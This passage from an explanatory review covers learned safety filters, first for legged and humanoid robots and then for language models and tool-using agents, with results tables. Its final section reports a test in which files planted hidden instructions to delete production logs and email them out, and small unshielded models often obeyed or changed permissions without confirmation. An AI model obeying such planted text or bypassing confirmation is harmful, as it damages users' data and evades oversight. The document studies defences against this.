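With the gameplay filter, the robot fell only at forces above the 50 N covered in training, but it took two and a half times as long to cross the rough ground as it did without a filter. Nguyen and colleagues caution against overinterpreting small differences, because nobody can repeat a hand-pulled tug exactly. The same caution applies to the Go2, which avoided falling in eight of ten runs with the filter and seven of ten with the manufacturer's own walking controller.

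A backup trained against the adversary withstood at least 100 N from every direction tested, while one trained against random pushes failed at 43 N from one side. Random pushes rarely combine the worst place, direction and timing.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that robots should meet a worst-case standard, since nobody certifies an elevator for 95% of the loads it is allowed to carry. Their gameplay filter fell far short of that standard in their own stress test. For each controller, they trained a new adversary in simulation to exploit its weaknesses, then ran 1,000 games. The gameplay filter kept the robot upright in 3% of games against the adversary trained for it. Some of the starting states may have been impossible to survive, but from the same states the filter survived 45% of games against an adversary trained for the critic-based filter, and 84% to 89% against random forces. The adversary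 inside the filter had therefore missed much stronger attacks. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such a filter should not be in "sole charge of a truly safety-critical system".

Better training can strengthen the adversary. With the training method from *MAGICS* (2024), a Go2 withstood pulls peaking above 120 N during a 25-second test. Wu and colleagues, who used the method for the filter in their touchdown game, note that it converges to a *local* solution, where neither player can gain by changing its policy slightly. A very different attack might still succeed.

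### Agile But Safe: judging the runner, not the rescue

The gameplay filter protects a robot against falls. To let a robot run fast among obstacles without hitting them, He and colleagues trained two policies for a four-legged Unitree Go1. The fast policy reached 3.1 m/s, and a recovery policy takes over in risky moments.

He and colleagues trained a critic to estimate whether the fast policy would reach the goal without a collision if it kept control, whereas most filters estimate whether the backup could still save the robot. They trained it on 200,000 simulated runs of the fast policy, with the robot's velocity, the goal's position and the distance to obstacles along 11 rays as inputs. Such a critic is easier to train because it doesn't have to find the best action in every state. It also addresses conservatism directly, since it should intervene only when the fast policy would have failed.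 However, a low score doesn't indicate whether the recovery policy can still help.

When the critic's safety score drops too low, the program searches nearby speeds and turning rates for the pair that brings the robot closest to the goal while still scoring as safe. The recovery policy then carries out that command. Because the critic's scores determine both when the recovery policy takes over and which command it follows, one wrong score can cause errors in both.

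He and colleagues trained three sets of policies and tested each in 10,000 simulated runs with eight closely spaced obstacles.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Harm budget (PPO-Lagrangian) | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

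The recovery policy prevented about three quarters of the collisions and reduced speed by 13%. It hardly raised the success rate, because in most of the runs where it prevented a collision, the robot then stayed stuck until time ran out. Halving the reward for speed, a simpler way to make the fast policy more cautious, lowered its collision rate only to 15.5%.

He and colleagues made the failure label in their data rise gradually over the ten steps before each collision, because a smooth network fits sudden events badly. Without this change, the protected robot collided in 14.7% of runs instead of 5.7%.

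On the real robot, the combination succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. It collided once in a dim corridor because the network that turns camera images into ray distances missed an object. He et al. add that the critic learned from stationary obstacles, so an object moving too fast for the recovery policy to dodge may still hit the robot.

### FAITH: a humanoid that falls the right way

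All these filters leave a gap when no safe action exists. A hard shove can make an accident unavoidable, and a filter that looks for the nearest safe action then has no answer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, address this with a third network, which corrects the task policy's action directly. It learns to output the action u that minimises

‖u − u_task‖² + λ·max{ 0, δ − Q(x, u) },

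where δ is a small safety margin and λ is a large penalty. If safe actions exist, the large penalty drives the correction towards the nearest one. If none does, the same formula favours the action with the least predicted harm, so the robot needs no separate emergency mode. The backup helps only in training. In use, the robot runs just the task policy and the correcting network, with no simulation.

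Zhang and colleagues tested a learned safety filter on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of a region representing a nearby person. A fall counted as safe if the robot stayed outside that region. Over 4,096 walking episodes, the filter raised the share of episodes without a violation from 80.37% to 99.95% (all but two episodes) and kept 97% of the reward.

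With a push at the start of each episode, the learned filter kept 85.45% of episodes safe, compared with 21.53% without a filter. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person, which reduced the reward by about a third. A much simpler filter, which treats the robot as a point with an adjustable velocity, reached 84.52% and kept most of the reward. The difference of less than one percentage point could be chance. Under pushes, the learned filter's clearer advantage is that it limits harm when it fails. In the episodes where every method failed, its average intrusion was the smallest, at 0.153 m against 0.165 m for the best of the simpler filters.

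Safety also depends on tuning. On a toy problem with two state variables, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its usual value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to practically zero. Leaving the backup's own runs out of the training data reduced the share to 84%, probably because the critic then had to score actions unlike any it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real G1 but reported no failure rates.

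### Learning the filter without a simulator

Simulated falls do no damage, so the methods above can learn from millions of them. For machines without a trustworthy simulator, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) learns the simulator too. "Dyna-style" refers to an older reinforcement learning idea in which a program trains on simulated experience from a model it has learned.

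The method starts from recorded data and repeats a cycle. It trains several networks to predict the machine's motion, and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that the predictions are unreliable. Using these networks as a model of the machine, it trains a filter to avoid both failures and regions where the predictions are unreliable. The filtered task policy then collects data on the actual machine, which makes the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can permit more actions. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter similarly avoids unreliable predictions by confining plans to the set Z of well-understood states.

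The filter network divides the space of actions in two and allows every action on one side, rather than choosing one. For a cart whose motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the network outputs a number w between −1 and 1. If w is positive, the filter allows commands of at least 2w − 1. An output of 0.1 rules out only commands below −0.8, while 0.75 rules out everything below 0.5. Training rewards small outputs, so the filter learns to restrict the policy as little as it can.

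Eisele and colleagues tested the method on simulated machines. On a cart-and-pole task, it caused at most one failure in each of ten training runs. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, and on both tasks it caused at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods. A learner with no safety mechanism earned more reward. The reliable region grew less on the walker than on the cart, and the walker's performance levelled off early. Eisele and colleagues see exploration in high-dimensional systems as a limitation. The filter protects the machine only where the learned model is accurate, and low disagreement among the model's networks doesn't prove accuracy, because networks trained on the same data can share an error.

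### Filters that work from camera images

Some failures are hard to express as a formula over positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Its *latent safety filter* works from camera images. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a *world model* predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier, trained on labelled examples, separates latent states that show a failure from those that don't. The safety Bellman equation is then used to train a critic and a backup on futures that the world model predicts, so this training doesn't require more spills on the real robot.

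Unfamiliar scenes are dangerous because every stage depends on the world model. Suppose a robot that has never seen a glass door produces the same latent state in front of one as in an open corridor. The classifier then detects no failure, the world model predicts an easy passage, and the critic gives a high score. Comparing these outputs would not reveal the error, because they all depend on the same wrong latent state. Even in a familiar scene, as Huriot and colleagues note, one latent state can represent several real situations, such as a scene with and without an object hidden behind another.

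One remedy is to measure the world model's uncertainty and treat highly uncertain regions as failures, so that the robot avoids them. Huriot and colleagues object that this can be far too cautious, because it keeps the robot out of new places that are safe.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Huriot and colleagues' alternative, *Adaptive Conformal Filtering*, leaves the critic unchanged and adjusts the minimum score an action needs. It is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a predictor's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction.

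After each step, the robot uses its new image to compute the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation for that step. If the critic's earlier score was higher than this value, the critic overestimated safety, and the difference is its error. The filter records these errors and sets an allowance q that should cover most of them. The task policy keeps control only if its action's score exceeds a threshold that includes q, so large recent errors raise the score an action needs.

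A *miss* is an error larger than the allowance. The filter aims for a miss rate α by adjusting a working value:

new αₜ = αₜ + η·(α − 1) after a miss, and αₜ + η·α otherwise.

A lower αₜ means a larger allowance. With Huriot and colleagues' settings of α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without one raises it by 0.01. If misses were more frequent than one step in five, αₜ would keep falling until the allowance became infinite. The backup would then take over and no further miss could occur, so the long-run miss rate can't exceed 20%. Over 1,000 steps, if αₜ starts at 0.2, the theorem limits the miss rate to 21.7%.

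The theorem bounds only the share of time steps at which the critic's score exceeds, by more than the current allowance, a value that the same critic helps to produce one step later. It doesn't bound the collision rate or the chance that any particular action is safe. In front of the glass door, the critic could give a high score at every step, and each score would agree with the next. The robot would then hit the door with no errors recorded, and the allowance would have shrunk along the way.

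Huriot and colleagues also state that at least 80% of the task policy's own steps will lead to states with an acceptable score. This doesn't follow, because the theorem averages over all steps, including the backup's. In one of their tests the backup was in control 42% of the time, so if all the failures the theorem allows fell on the task policy's steps, about 35% of those steps could lead to states with an unacceptable score.

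That test used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium with image observations. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe score | Steps with the backup in control | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

The adaptive threshold greatly reduced the number of low scores without making the filter intervene much more. But "unsafe" here refers to the critic's score, so neither the theorem nor the table covers collisions. With either filter, the car also reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one.

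*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (September 2026) added filters to already trained cruise control policies and found no such benefit. The adaptive rule's safety rate was 2.2 percentage points lower than a fixed rule's, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.6 points higher. A robust rule beat the adaptive one by 7.2 points.

### What remains of the guarantee

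To guarantee safety, a switching filter needs a known set of states within which the backup can always keep the machine. If one neural network defines the boundary of that set and another acts as the backup, neither comes with a proof. One reason to trust them more than the task policy is that they only have to avoid one kind of failure. Engineers can also train them against an adversary and test them separately from any task. None of this proves that they will keep the machine safe.

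Simulating the backup before each action restores part of the safety guarantee. Bastani's simulations assumed a known model and no disturbances. For a walking robot, the simulation also includes a learned adversary that chooses disturbances. If the simulated robot falls, the adversary has found a disturbance within the permitted range that defeats the backup, so the alarm is justified as long as the simulator is accurate. If the robot doesn't fall, a stronger adversary might still have found a disturbance that makes it fall.

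A check that takes more computation closes this gap. In *ISAACS*, which led to the gameplay filter, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac simulated the learned backup and then computed a region around its path that contains every path the permitted disturbances could produce. They allowed the task policy's action only if the whole region was free of collisions. This gives a safety certificate for an untrusted network, as long as the model and the range of disturbances are right. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the filter intervened five times as often as a least-restrictive one computed on a grid, and they gave up the certificate to avoid that much interference.

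A known resting state also helps, because a learned backup then only has to bring the robot there. On the S40, the simple controller that holds the stance withstood forces of at least 140 N from every direction tested, matching or exceeding the learned backup. Requiring the simulated run to end in a resting state also keeps a short forecast from being too optimistic. In simulation, the gameplay filter prevented every fall even when it simulated only ten steps ahead, though it intervened more often. A version that only checked for falls within those ten steps did worse than no filter, because it missed falls that came slightly later. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the set of resting stances by experiment, so the safety of those stances is not proved.

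The target has to be a state the robot can stay in. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 had to jump a 25 cm gap. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall on landing or soon after. A filter that also required it to stay safe after landing succeeded significantly more often.

Statistical tests can replace proof only under assumptions that a safety filter tends to break. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to calculate how much a critic may overrate safety. This calculation assumes that the robot will encounter the same mix of states in use as in the calibration data. The paper acknowledges that the filter itself may break this assumption, because switching to the backup at different moments leads the robot to different states. Counting failures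 with the finished filter in place avoids the problem but takes many runs. Ten crossings of rough ground without a fall are consistent with a fall rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1%, the S40 would need about 300 crossings without a fall, on ground typical of where it will work, and another 300 each time someone retrains the backup.

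## Safety filters for language models and software agents

A *language model* writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. An *agent* is a language model whose output also acts on something, for instance by deleting a file, buying a product or steering a car. The usual protection for both is a *guardrail*, a classifier that reads the request or the output and blocks whatever looks harmful. A guardrail is equivalent to a machine's safety monitor whose only backup action is to stop.

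Control engineers have tried to replace such guardrails with the kind of filters they build for vehicles and robots. Early attempts constrained the text itself, while later ones consider its effects.

### Limiting how fast a text may get worse

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, compared a language model to a car and its text to the car's path. They used a score h(x) that is positive for acceptable text x and negative for unacceptable text, and applied the barrier condition to it in steps. A token t may come next only if

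h(x + t) ≥ r · h(x),

where x + t is the text with the token added, and r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score that must remain. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 100%.

Suppose a model has written "We liked the hotel, and the staff were", which scores 0.5 for positive sentiment, and is considering four words.

| Next word | Original probability | Score with this word | Probability, r = 0 | Probability, r = 0.4 | Probability, r = 1 |
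|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 40% | 0.6 | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| always | 30% | 0.3 | 33% | 43% | 0 |
| busy | 20% | 0.1 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| rude | 10% | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0, the filter is an ordinary blocklist that rejects only words that make the score negative. At r = 0.4, it also rejects "busy", because the score would fall below 0.2 in a single step. At r = 1, the score may never fall. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, this rescaling is the smallest change to the probabilities that obeys the rule, so CBF-LLM is a projecting filter.

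It is less clear whether the barrier rule improves on a blocklist. In the 2024 test, the filter rejected an average of 210 tokens per text when used as a blocklist, 138 at r = 0.2 and 162 at r = 0.7. In the 2025 test, which used 50 openings from Reddit posts, it rejected 368 as a blocklist, 299 at r = 0.2 and 469 at r = 0.4. Another language model rated the texts for positivity, and the ratings were about the same for every r from 0 to 0.6. The ratings were much higher at r = 1, but the filter rejected over 10,000 tokens per text and the output sometimes degenerated into strings of hashtags.

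The filter also has to apply the score to unfinished sentences, although the classifier behind it was trained on whole texts. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might cut off at "clumsy". Their remedy is to generate several tokens before checking the score, which takes longer.

### ReGuard: steering away instead of refusing

A filter on words can't tell whether buying one more item will overdraw an account. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore define failure by what happens in the world. Their guardrail, ReGuard, has the same parts as the learned filters for walking robots:

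- **State.** The true state might be a car's position or the contents of a shopping cart. The guardrail receives only a text description of it, which a language model encodes as a latent state.
- **Action.** The agent's action is a piece of text. Software, or a person following advice, turns it into a physical or digital action.
- **Failure.** A margin measures the distance to failure. For the car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for the shopper it is the budget minus the cart total.

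Looking ahead matters in the shopping task because the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart is $40 over budget and its five most expensive items cost $10, $9, $8, $8 and $7. Removing all five saves $42, which is enough. If the agent first removes a $1 item, it can save at most $36 in total, so failure is unavoidable even though four removals remain.

ReGuard learns a safety critic from simulated runs, using almost the same discounted safety Bellman equation as the robots' critics. (For driving, a second margin rewards reaching the goal.) A language model outputs a number for every possible token, which normally sets that token's probability. Pandya and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so that these numbers estimate safety instead. The world changes only when the agent finishes its text, so the margin stays the same for tokens in the middle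 of an action. Training considers only tokens to which the original model assigns a fairly high probability, because otherwise the output could turn into gibberish.

One network serves as both monitor and backup. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise ReGuard substitutes the highest-scoring action, such as a turn away from the obstacle. This switching filter would be least-restrictive if the scores were exact.

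### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles, and the agent chose whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail control the car by itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, but with the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
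| Model trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did about eight percentage points worse when it read text instead of exact coordinates. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap between ReGuard and current models is probably smaller. ReGuard's monitor blocked only 1% of the actions from which the best available recovery could have kept the car safe, but it let through 44% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the backup's ability to recover.

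They then used ReGuard to protect three other language models, and compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, that they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it signaled a stop. It didn't increase the number of cars that reached the goal, and a real car moving at speed can't stop instantly. Giving LlamaGuard a learned recovery policy hardly helped, because its training labels recorded only whether the next step caused a crash, and recovery was often impossible by the time it raised the alarm. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

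The shopping test had a $50 budget and only eight starting carts. ReGuard kept seven carts within budget, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model ReGuard was built on kept five within budget. A difference of two carts is weak evidence, and staying under budget doesn't mean the shopper got the right goods.

In the third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard spoke only if it judged the driver's intended action unsafe, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with ReGuard intervening at 62% of steps. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding warnings, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard learned to name the danger and write its instruction in capitals. However, its prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test measured persuasion more than judgement. Relying on advice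 also gives a backup a new weakness, because the person may ignore it.

### Where the dynamics come from

For plain text, the next state is exactly the current text plus one token, so CBF-LLM needs no separate model of the dynamics. Filters that act inside the network do need one, and the models they use are heavily simplified.

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, use the network's internal representation of the latest token as the state and assume the model always picks the most likely next token. They learn a value that predicts the worst future safety score if nobody intervenes. When this value falls to a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the representation and applies the one with the highest value. They call this least-restrictive, but a low value means only that the model would fail if left alone,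 which can be true before failure is close to unavoidable.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) assumes the filter can move the model's internal state in any direction at any speed. A formula then gives the nearest permitted correction, which makes steering 58 to 79 times faster than the closest rival method. The method greatly reduced the success of attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers. Its guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures what is harmful.

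Agents need a model of the software or people they affect. Pandya and colleagues used simulators, but acknowledge that many domains have no simulator with reliable safety signals. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested with four models whether a language model could predict the consequences instead. When a guardrail blocked actions with bad predicted outcomes, compliance with safety rules in office-style tasks rose by 3 to 10 points. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three. The guardrail used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. Predictions became less reliable further ahead, where they matter most for a safety filter. Some of the safety gain remained when the researchers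 corrupted the predictions, so accurate predictions can't have been its only source.

### What a distance to failure means for text

A toxicity score just inside the limit is harder to interpret than a shopping cart $5 under budget, because the score is a classifier's estimate. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in a continuous-time model of a language model, controlling only the first token is enough to turn almost any reasonable safety function into a barrier function. According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), this result applies to toxicity classifiers for almost every choice of the model's weights. The theorem removes a difficulty common in robotics, where motor limits make a valid barrier hard to find. But it can't correct a classifier that mistakes a polite threat for harmless text.

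Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that existing barrier filters also let a text come arbitrarily close to the threshold. Their filter keeps the text a set distance from the threshold and, under stated conditions, tolerates disturbances up to a size they can compute.

Another option is to replace the distance with a probability. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, estimate the chance V that the model, left alone, would finish the text safely, and block any token that takes V below a threshold c. This comes from statistics rather than control theory, but it gives a rare upper limit on conservatism. If a model answers every prompt safely with probability p, the filter disturbs at most a share

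c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

of the answers that would have been safe anyway. For p = 95%, this is 1.3% at c = 0.2 and 5.3% at c = 0.5. The formula requires the exact V. With a learned estimate, the threshold has to be calibrated on held-out safe answers.

Users may also define failure differently. ReGuard learns a fixed definition, which its designers list as a limitation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot filter that takes the definition as a written instruction while it runs, without retraining for each new one.

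### Stopping, undoing and trusting the backup

A text generator has no momentum, so it can stop after any token and remain at rest, although half an answer to a medical emergency might do harm. Unlike an aircraft, it can also undo its recent steps, provided nobody has read the text yet. *RBCBF* uses this by returning to an earlier point in the text and applying barrier control from there.

An agent loses this advantage once its actions have lasting effects. It can't recall a payment, and if it is driving, doing nothing is itself an action. Its backup then has to act well, and ReGuard's backup is another learned network. Even when that network drove from the start, it failed in nearly a fifth of runs. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, but suggest adding a statistical one after training. They argue that ordinary guardrails also lack a guarantee and don't provide a way to recover.

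### A certificate from an agent's logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how to give agents that can safely stop much of the guarantee that shields provide in small simulated worlds. It describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "has permission to write" and "the user has confirmed". The agent's actions are types of command, including HALT, which hands control to a human. The shield lists the permitted commands for each combination of facts.

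The engineers must list every possible result of each command, but the probabilities come from logs of past runs. The method puts a range around each probability and calculates the worst risk of irreversible harm within k more steps:

V_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over probabilities q that fit the logs, of the average of V_(k−1)(s′) under q.

For example, with 4,000 records for each of 96 situation-command pairs, each with two possible results, the method estimates all the probabilities to within about 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If a pair has too few records, the calculation assumes the worst possible result. It also assumes the worst choice of permitted commands, so the certificate remains valid if someone replaces the language model.

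Baheri and Wei tested this in a small file system where an agent had to make an authorised change. The 4,000 logged runs contained no harmful sequence. One shield treated the logged frequencies as exact, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and it failed against an adversary every time. The cautious shield forbade 4.2% of the situation-command pairs and stopped the adversary. They then ran seven controllers behind the cautious shield for 150 runs each. Six of the controllers used small language models. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

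| Controller | Harmful runs, no shield | Harmful runs, shield | Task done, no shield | Task done, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the shield because it kept trying to change permissions before asking for confirmation. After the shield blocked the command and prompted the model for another, the model got the confirmation it had skipped. None of the 1,050 shielded runs caused harm, which is consistent with an average harm rate of up to 0.29%.

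The guarantee made the shield more conservative in a second test, a grid world with known probabilities. The shield certified a risk of at most 7.2%, although the true worst case was 0.9%, and it forbade half of the available moves. With all the logged data it would have forbidden only a quarter, but the proof requires the designer to fix the number of records in advance and discard the rest.

The certificate depends on the assumption that the chosen facts include everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. If the omitted history can shift the probabilities by one percentage point per step, the bound on the risk over ten steps grows by up to ten points. When Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, their statistical test detected the omission. They acknowledge that such a test can reveal an inadequate list of facts but can't prove that a list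 is complete.
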